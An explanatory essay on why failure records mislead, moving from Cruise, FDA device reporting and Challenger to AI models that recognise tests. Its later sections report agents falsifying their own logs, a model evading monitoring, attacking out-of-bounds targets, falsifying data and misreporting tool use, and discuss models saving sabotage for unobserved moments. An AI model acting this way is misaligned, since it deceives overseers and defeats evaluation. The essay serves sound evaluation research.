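A record can count failures correctly and still omit the most important fact about one of them. On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car ran over her and stopped. It didn't detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

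According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees summarised the crash for NHTSA on a video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical problems stopped that part from playing. They gave NHTSA a copy of the video the same day, but the company left the dragging out of its first written report and out of a second on October 11. NHTSA's *Consent Order* dates the first written account of the dragging to November 3.

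California revoked Cruise's licence to carry passengers without a driver (Fortune, 2024). The company admitted that it had filed a false report, agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and paid NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty. The state's utilities commission fined it another $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

The federal database would have shown one crash with or without the missing fact. But anyone who read only the first two reports would have blamed the human driver and missed a separate failure in Cruise's software. The obvious way to catch such an omission is to compare the written account with the video and the car's logs. When Cruise reviewed its earlier reports, it added missing details to four more of them, all about low-speed crashes.

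The consent order also required Cruise to report every 90 days on the miles its cars drove in each postcode, its software updates, its known traffic violations, and the results that would lead it to expand or shrink its service. NHTSA can evidently collect most of the data needed for a usable track record, including mileage, but in this case it did so only after Cruise had misled it.

### Reports the public couldn't see

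Companies may also report failures fully to a regulator that doesn't make the reports public. The FDA's public database, MAUDE, lets doctors look up injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. But from 1997 to 2019, the agency let some manufacturers send summaries of known problems to an internal database instead. According to KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, MAUDE received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers in 2016, while the internal database received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. A doctor who checked only MAUDE would have seen less than 1% of the total.

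The programme had a reasonable purpose. In its early days, about 15 staff had to review thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical. Shuren explained for the FDA in *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that summaries let reviewers concentrate on new dangers. But a former head of the agency told KFF Health News that he had never heard of the programme, so he could not have warned doctors to allow for it.

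After a stapler locked up during an operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. A survey like this can show that a nearly empty database is probably missing reports, though it can't measure a failure rate.

Even regulators' advisers can receive an incomplete count of reports. In February 2019 the FDA showed an advisory panel 476 reports from 2017 about a type of pelvic mesh. KFF Health News' *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports* found that the panel was not told about nearly 12,000 others, which manufacturers had compiled from lawsuits. The FDA said those reports lacked the detail to answer the panel's question, but it still ordered the mesh off the market later.

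The FDA ended the summary programme in June 2019 and released more than 6 million reports, according to ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*. Manufacturers can still ask for other exemptions, according to FDA's *MDR Data Files*. A regulator that has good reasons to keep reports confidential can still publish how many it holds. The FDA began requiring public totals under the programme in 2017. California's yearly summary of AI incidents will be anonymised, so its usefulness will depend partly on whether it gives complete totals.

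### Thin reports on AI devices

Publishing every report doesn't help much if the reports lack basic facts. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 MAUDE reports linked to 823 AI devices. None included where the event happened, and 73% didn't indicate whether a health professional had made the report, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Without the location, readers can't tell whether a program fails mainly in one hospital, where the patients may differ from those in its training data.

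The labels could also be wrong. Two reports listed a death, but the text of each indicated that the device didn't cause it. Another listed an injury after a heart scan analysis missed a problem, but the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst.

Some faults can't appear in a report about one patient. Babic and colleagues imagine a program that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 have it. The program is badly wrong, but any single patient without the disease could have been one of the expected 20%. To find such faults, manufacturers would have to compare predictions with outcomes across many patients. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA an update every three months.

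A device with no reports may still be faulty. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices, and manufacturers recalled 43 of them. For 22 of the recalled devices, the researchers found no report in the MAUDE database and no safety notice in a database covering 18 European countries. They matched devices by name, so they may have missed some reports or notices, and a manufacturer can discover a fault before anyone reports it. Recalls were still more common among devices with a report or notice (27%) than among the others (2.7%).

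### Easy cases first

A business that introduces an AI agent usually starts with simple work, which is sensible but makes the agent look better than the people who keep the difficult cases. Suppose the agent handles mostly simple refunds and leaves most of the disputed ones to clerks:

| | Errors on simple refunds | Errors on disputed refunds | Share of disputed refunds | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
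| Agent | 0.10% | 2.0% | 5% | 0.20% |
| Clerks | 0.08% | 1.5% | 50% | 0.79% |

The clerks are better at both kinds of refund, but their overall error rate is four times the agent's. If the agent handled the clerks' mix of cases, its error rate would be 1.05%.

A good record on easy cases can hide poor performance on hard ones. Utah's original rule for Doctronic's prescription renewals carried this risk, because easy renewals of allergy tablets counted towards giving the system more freedom to renew blood thinners. Institutions can reduce this risk by publishing results by difficulty and comparing people and machines on the same mix of cases. Waymo's researchers make such a comparison when they weight human crashes by where Waymo's cars drive.

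### Errors that people quietly correct

Suppose the refund agent proposes a wrong amount in 300 of 10,000 cases, and staff correct 290 of them before any money moves. The payment records show ten errors, a rate of 0.1%. If the owner relies on that figure and lets the agent work alone, the error rate will rise to 3%.

In Doctronic's pilot, a count of safety incidents would have left out the 9% of recommended renewals that physicians initially objected to. The public knows about them only because the state also published how often physicians agreed. Tesla's crash figures for supervised driving don't come with a second measure like this.

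Doctors can also compensate for a bad program by ignoring it. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical emergency department whose doctors find a program useless and stop consulting it. The doctors have no reason to report a malfunction, so its record stays clean.

Counting corrections is better than counting only final errors, but corrections can also fall because staff miss more errors. If staff become careless and correct 200 of the 300 errors instead of 290, the agent will seem to have improved while wrong payments rise from ten to 100. This is a realistic worry, since *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) cites several experiments in which people often accepted incorrect advice from AI systems.

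The shop should therefore save each proposal before anyone edits it, and test the reviewers as well as the agent. It could slip a few deliberately wrong proposals into the queue and count how many of them the staff catch. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, with fake images of weapons.

### Changed definitions and missing products

If a shop stops counting errors of less than $5, its record will immediately improve. Suppose it counted 30 errors in March, including 18 of $5 or more, and 20 in April under the new rule. The published count falls from 30 to 20, although errors of $5 or more rose from 18 to 20. Counting March's errors under both rules would reveal the increase.

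National statistics have misled people when the rules for recording changed. US employers recorded fewer workplace injuries each year for most of the 1990s, and in 1999 the Secretary of Labor credited employers and workers with making safety a priority. Lee Friedman and Linda Forst later studied the longer trend and attributed 2 million of the 2.4 million decline in injuries and illnesses (83%) to changes in the federal recordkeeping rules, according to an extract published by The Pump Handle (2007). The 2025 changes to NHTSA's crash-reporting order could mislead readers of driverless-car statistics in the same way.

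An average can also improve because the worst products have left it. Suppose eight of ten AI agents fail 10 times per 100,000 tasks and the other two fail 100 times. The average is 28, but if the two worst agents leave the market, it falls to 10 without any agent having improved. Cruise's robotaxis had a crash rate in San Francisco well above that of human ride-hailing drivers. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, so an average of the robotaxi companies operating in 2026 would exclude it. That average is the right one for choosing a taxi today, but it is a poor guide to how risky the next new robotaxi company will be.

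Researchers can avoid this error by listing every product at the start and following each one, including those that fail. Ren and colleagues did this for AI medical devices. They needed a long follow-up, because half the recalls came more than 458 days after the FDA authorised the device.

### Challenger and the warnings people survived

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in a booster rocket that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after several earlier flights, all of which had landed safely.

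In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA and the boosters' manufacturer came to accept this damage. Each time it appeared, engineers analysed it, concluded that the joint still had a safety margin, and approved the next flight. They began to expect damage that had once surprised them. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken safety rules, and argued that the danger was so hard for them to see because they had mostly followed the rules.

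Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, compared NASA's reliance on past successful flights to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot is little comfort for the next. On one flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail. NASA called this a safety factor of three, although the design allowed for no erosion.

The engineers also left out flights without O-ring damage when they discussed, on the evening before the launch, whether cold weather made the damage worse. They saw no clear pattern because damage had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on three of the 20 flights with joint temperatures of 66°F or above, compared with all four at 63°F or below. Challenger's joints were far colder than those on any of these flights.

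Operators of AI agents now get similar warnings. OpenAI had some before the Hugging Face attack, though that doesn't prove that its staff had come to regard such behaviour as normal. Kasneci and Kasneci expect the problem to be common, because when a system works satisfactorily, people's reliance on it grows faster than the evidence justifies, and severe failures may be too rare to correct them. They argue this but haven't measured how often it happens.

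An institution can guard against this by recording near misses separately from successes and deciding in advance which ones will stop the system. Austin's school district kept a separate record of near misses when it counted the times Waymo's vehicles illegally passed school buses.

### Records that look too bad

Better reporting can make a safe system look dangerous. Türkiye passed a workplace safety law in 2012. *Asymmetric impact of the 2012 Occupational Health and Safety Law* finds that the rate of reported injuries rose from 627 per 100,000 in 2012 to 2,864 in 2019. Immediately after the law, the rate jumped 584 per 100,000 above the earlier trend. Workplaces rarely become twice as dangerous so quickly, so most of the jump probably came from better reporting, though some of the later rise may be real.

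American hospitals offer a clearer example, because auditors measured both the harm and the reporting. The inspector general of the US health department examined the records of 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018 and found 299 cases of harm. Hospitals had missed 49% of them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, compared with 86% in an audit published in 2012. In each period, about a quarter of patients had suffered harm. Hospitals' own systems would have contained 14 of every 100 cases in the earlier period and 51 in the later one, so anyone who saw only those systems would have thought that harm had more than tripled.

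A rise in reports is much harder to interpret when nobody has done an audit. Reports to the FDA about TruDi, a device that guides surgeons during sinus operations, rose from eight to 100 after its maker added AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket*. The AI may have made the device worse, but surgeons may also have used it more often, or lawsuits may have prompted more reports. The device's current owner told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using it when something went wrong (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*). The number of operations before and after the change would help show how much of the rise came from greater use.

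Counting reported incidents can make more open companies look less safe. Babic and colleagues found that most of the reports they studied concerned two products, and they warn that the manufacturers of those products may simply have reported more diligently than others. The same applies to AI developers. If no newspaper had asked Google about Gemini's hacking of three companies, Google's list of known incidents might have been shorter without Gemini being any safer.

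Institutions can distinguish better reporting from worse performance by comparing minor events with ones that are hard to overlook. If an AI developer improves its monitoring, reports of near misses should rise sharply while reports of serious harm stay about the same. If both rise by a similar proportion and use hasn't grown, the system has probably become more dangerous.

### Rewards for low counts

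Suppose a shop manager gets a bonus for every month with fewer than five reported refund errors. After the fourth report, staff know that the next one will cost the manager that month's bonus. The bonus may encourage more careful work, but it also encourages staff to leave errors unreported, which is easier.

Banning punishment for honest reports helps. *OSHA's electronic recordkeeping rule could chill injury prevention* (Leemann, 2016) describes a US rule that forbids employers to retaliate against workers who report injuries. But a ban doesn't remove subtler incentives to underreport, such as the manager's bonus. A better bonus would depend on how complete the reports are. If an audit finds ten errors and staff had already reported nine, they deserve credit for the nine, and the manager should be held responsible for the tenth. Regulators can apply the same principle by punishing concealment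 more heavily than the failure itself. Cruise, for example, paid its federal penalties for what it left out of its reports.

Proposals differ on how much companies should have to report. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that broad or vague duties can discourage companies from taking part or overwhelm officials with poor reports. They would at first require reports only of narrowly defined, severe events and leave the rest voluntary. This would keep the workload manageable, but California's narrow definition shows how such a limit can lose information. The brief notices that Arnold and Llerena propose would lose less.

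A legal duty to report harm doesn't guarantee reports either. In the inspector general's sample, hospitals reported five of the 15 cases of harm that they had noticed and were required to report to outside authorities, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

### Evidence outside the company's control

Most of the checks described so far need information that the operator holds. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) notes that private companies have most of the evidence about how AI systems perform after release. Publishing exposure would help outsiders spot suspicious records. If two shops use the same agent for similar refunds and one reports a tenth as many errors per refund, an auditor knows to check that shop's record first. Published definitions, with a dated note of every change, would let outsiders recalculate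 old totals.

Logs held by someone else, like the Austin school district's camera footage, would give more protection, because an operator couldn't later leave out an awkward event. For AI agents, a copy of each action could go immediately to an independent auditor's system, which neither the agent nor the developer can alter. This would guard against tampering by agents as well as by dishonest companies, since OpenAI's agents sometimes succeeded in falsifying logs of their own actions.

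Developers will object that logs contain customers' private data and trade secrets. They could keep the logs and give the auditor only a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The auditor could later confirm that a log was unaltered without having stored its contents. A fingerprint can't show that the developer logged everything, so auditors would also need to compare the logs with outside evidence, such as bank payments or customers' complaints.

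Someone also has to read the reports. The FDA receives over two million a year about medical devices. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospitals investigated few of the cases of patient harm they noticed, and that even fewer led to safety improvements.

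## Can past behaviour vouch for a system that may know it is tested?

People can distort a track record through what they report, but a record can also mislead if the system behaves differently when it is measured. When the shop applies the error rate from checked refunds to unchecked ones, it assumes that the agent makes mistakes at the same rate in both. Engineers seldom need to defend this assumption for a jet engine, because an engine can't tell a test stand from a flight. A language model can often tell from a request that it is being tested, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness.

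### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. On September 18, 2015, the EPA accused the company of breaking the law.

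According to the agency's notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software detected tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. These inputs closely matched the official test procedure.

The laboratory measurements of Volkswagen's cars were accurate, but testing another 10,000 cars in the same way would have produced 10,000 more passes and no information about emissions on the road. The EPA then told manufacturers that it would add evaluations designed to look for software that reduces emissions only during tests, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*.

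Volkswagen's software had no aims of its own, and people at the company wrote the rule that made it behave differently during emissions tests. An AI model could acquire a similar rule in training without anyone writing it or knowing about it.

### An informant who can wait

In the economics paper *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studies a human version of the problem. Someone must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain and can be judged only by what the person does. Suppose an official relies on an informant who may be a friend or an enemy. An enemy gains by misleading the official, but a lie would expose him and end the relationship. He may therefore tell the truth while the stakes are low and "cash in" on his reputation when they are high.

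Suppose an official consults an adviser who may be a friend or an enemy. An enemy could gain $50 by lying about a minor matter, but if he waits, there is a 90% chance that the official will later consult him on a matter where a lie would bring him $10,000. Waiting is worth $9,000 on average, so he tells the truth about the minor matter, just as a friend would. The adviser's honesty therefore gives the official no evidence of whether he is a friend or an enemy. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little uncertainty about a player's motives can make it worthwhile for the player to build a reputation early in a game.

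Raising the stakes in steps may not expose someone who is waiting for the best time to lie. Suppose he would gain twice as much by lying on each assignment as on the one before, and there is always a 90% chance of another. Waiting for the next assignment is then worth 1.8 times as much as lying now, so he stays honest until the stakes stop rising. If the stakes stay level and he expects no promotion, waiting is worth only 0.9 times as much, so he has no reason to delay. A long period at one level can therefore reveal more than a quick series of promotions, which matters to anyone who gives an AI agent more autonomy in steps.

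Sobel's informant has interests and plans ahead. Even if a current AI model can recognise a test, it may not have interests or plan ahead in a comparable way.

### What 100 clean tests show

Suppose an evaluator must decide whether an agent is safe, meaning it never misbehaves, or conditional, meaning it misbehaves whenever it classifies a situation as unobserved. If a conditional agent would recognise every test, both kinds would pass every test, so the results can't distinguish them. An evaluator who was 90% confident before testing that the agent was safe should still be 90% confident after a million clean tests.

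Now suppose that the conditional agent mistakes 2% of tests for real use and misbehaves in those. Its chance of passing 100 independent tests is

0.98^100 ≈ 0.133.

A safe agent is certain to pass them all, so passing them all multiplies the odds that the agent is safe by 1 ÷ 0.133, or about 7.5. The evaluator's confidence that it is safe rises from 90% to 98.5%. If that confidence had started at 50%, it would have risen to 88%.

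| Tests the conditional agent mistakes for real use | Odds favouring "safe" after 100 clean tests | After 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 1.1 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2% | 7.5 to 1 | About 600 million to 1 |

The last figure holds only if the tests are independent. If all 1,000 tests share one telltale phrase, and there is a 2% chance that the agent doesn't realise the phrase signals a test, the odds are only 1 ÷ 0.98, or 1.02 to 1. A few hundred tests that differ from one another can provide more evidence than thousands of variations on one scenario.

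Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) point out in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that a model might sabotage work only where it was highly confident that nobody would catch it. A model cautious enough to treat every doubtful case as a test would rarely make the mistakes that expose it.

### How often models recognise tests

Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by asking a model whether a conversation comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five such questions about each. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored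 higher than their company's older ones.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped prepare from evidence published before December 2025, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. It warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

Standard tests can be very easy to spot. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judge which of its own earlier runs were tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The main clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions. If a system misbehaved whenever it failed to recognise a test, but recognised 98.9% of them, a safe system would be only about three times as likely to produce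 100 clean results. But GPT-5.2 saw each completed run and was asked about it directly, so it may recognise fewer tests while working on them.

More realistic tests are harder to recognise. Souly and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, simulated a coding assistant and gave it tasks from the institute's daily work. When models were shown a simulated session and a real one and asked which was simulated, the best model was right 62% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Models recognised the simulation more often when its tasks offered a chance to sabotage AI safety research. Better simulation may not solve this, because companies don't yet give models many high-stakes tasks, so being given one suggests a test.

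Evaluators also read the reasoning that models write before they answer and count how often it mentions testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that spent three days testing Astra for deception and sabotage:

| Model | Tests | Runs that mentioned testing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (preview) | UK institute's research scenarios | 17.1% |
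| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK institute's research scenarios | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's deception and sabotage tests | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests, with the same reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests, with maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |

The UK and Apollo figures aren't comparable with each other because their scenarios differ. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's reasoning contained mentions of an alignment test (one that checks whether a model follows its developer's intentions) in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in alignment tests.

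These counts are minimums, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in writing. Anthropic acknowledges this about its Mythos 5 model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam mentioned testing about as often in most of its safety tests as in real traffic, but it doesn't treat the absence of a mention as proof that the model was unaware. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when told to, which makes its written reasoning weaker evidence.

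### Recognition, behaviour and intent

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) measures the effect on behaviour separately from recognition, by comparing a model's responses to equivalent requests in test-like and ordinary settings. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in the test-like setting and 80% in the ordinary one, the gap is 15 percentage points. Even a large gap doesn't prove that the model recognised the test, since it may be reacting to a superficial difference in format.

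Researchers get stronger evidence by changing a model's awareness that it is being tested. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and could take more when researchers removed that reasoning. In those experiments, ordinary test results made the models look safer than they were.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK institute put Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises, and in 60 of 499 runs it attacked targets outside the exercise. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to two in 500. In its reasoning, Astra often considered, correctly, that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had concluded that nothing was real, the attacks would be much weaker evidence of how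 it behaves in the real world. The institute adds that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting out of bounds, so Astra's correct guess in one test is weak evidence that it would act safely in a real environment.

A model may recognise a test but misjudge what the evaluators want. OpenAI gives the example of a model that realises it is in an alignment test but wrongly concludes that the test rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones.

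None of this shows that a model intends to deceive. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) discusses a model that researchers trained to add labels called type hints to its code during tests but not in real use. Its behaviour depends on whether it classifies a situation as a test, but the labels aren't evidence of a plan to deceive. OpenAI uses the term "oversight gaming" for cases in which a model's reasoning about grading or monitoring seems to lead to behaviour that undermines the test. It identifies these cases by having another model read the reasoning, and it acknowledges that this can't prove what caused the behaviour.

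Intent matters most for predicting what a model will do with more power. A habit that depends on the format of a request should show up in small matters as well as large ones, but a system pursuing a goal might save its misbehaviour for when it would gain the most, as Sobel's enemy does.

### From low stakes to high stakes

Sceptics think that a good record at low stakes can't justify trust at high stakes, and Apollo's results show why. In a simulated research task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 17 of 10,000. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because Astra showed so much awareness of being evaluated and there was so little time for testing. Transformer, an AI news publication, argues that this awareness is more worrying because Astra's reasoning has also become harder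 to monitor.

The sceptics' argument applies even if the tests are realistic. An agent that has handled only $50 refunds, even real ones, has never had the opportunity that control of a $1 million payment would bring. If its behaviour depends on the size of the opportunity, more small refunds can't show how it would handle the larger payment.

Developers can best answer this doubt by examining real use as well as tests. GPT-5.2 mistook only about 5% of real conversations for tests. If it misbehaved in one in 1,000 of the others, auditors who examined 10,000 randomly chosen past conversations would expect to find about nine cases. The model could not predict which conversations they would choose. Auditors would therefore soon detect a general switch like Volkswagen's, from good behaviour in tests to bad behaviour in real use, provided they could recognise the misbehaviour.

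Another check is to compare a model's predicted behaviour with its behaviour after release. Williams and colleagues took real conversations, removed everything after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to predict how often the model would misbehave after release, then measured the actual rate. Across 60 comparisons covering three GPT-5 models, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. If the models had generally behaved much better before release than afterwards, the predictions would have been consistently too low.

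GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web in 35.2 of every 100,000 cases, 21 times the rate researchers had predicted. They attribute most of their largest prediction errors to differences between the simulated and real software, so a model can behave differently in testing and in use for reasons other than knowing it is being tested.

OpenAI applied the same method to Astra on 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a reduction of 53%. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model had shown it. On those tasks, the reduction was about 57%. The awareness Astra expressed in its reasoning therefore doesn't explain its better result, though awareness it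 didn't express still could.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. Li and colleagues cite studies that found internal signals distinguishing tests from real use, and others that changed safety-related behaviour by strengthening or suppressing those signals. An evaluator could suppress the signal for "test" and repeat the tests. More misbehaviour would show that the original results had been misleading. No change would be reassuring, but only if the evaluator had suppressed the right signal. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* warns that researchers may detect a signal that has no effect on behaviour. Outsiders usually can't run such experiments on the leading commercial models because they don't have access to the internal activity.

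Evidence from real use is convincing when it is used to rule out a model that misbehaves whenever it seems to be unobserved, but much weaker for ruling out one that misbehaves only on rare occasions when it has much to gain. Williams and colleagues accept that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million, and that old conversations may not reveal failures that a model's new capabilities make possible.

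The shop can therefore use a good record on $50 refunds to justify more refunds of about that size. Before letting the agent make much larger payments, the shop needs protection that doesn't depend on the agent's motives. A fixed limit or a person's approval, for example, would keep the reward for betrayal small, in Sobel's terms.
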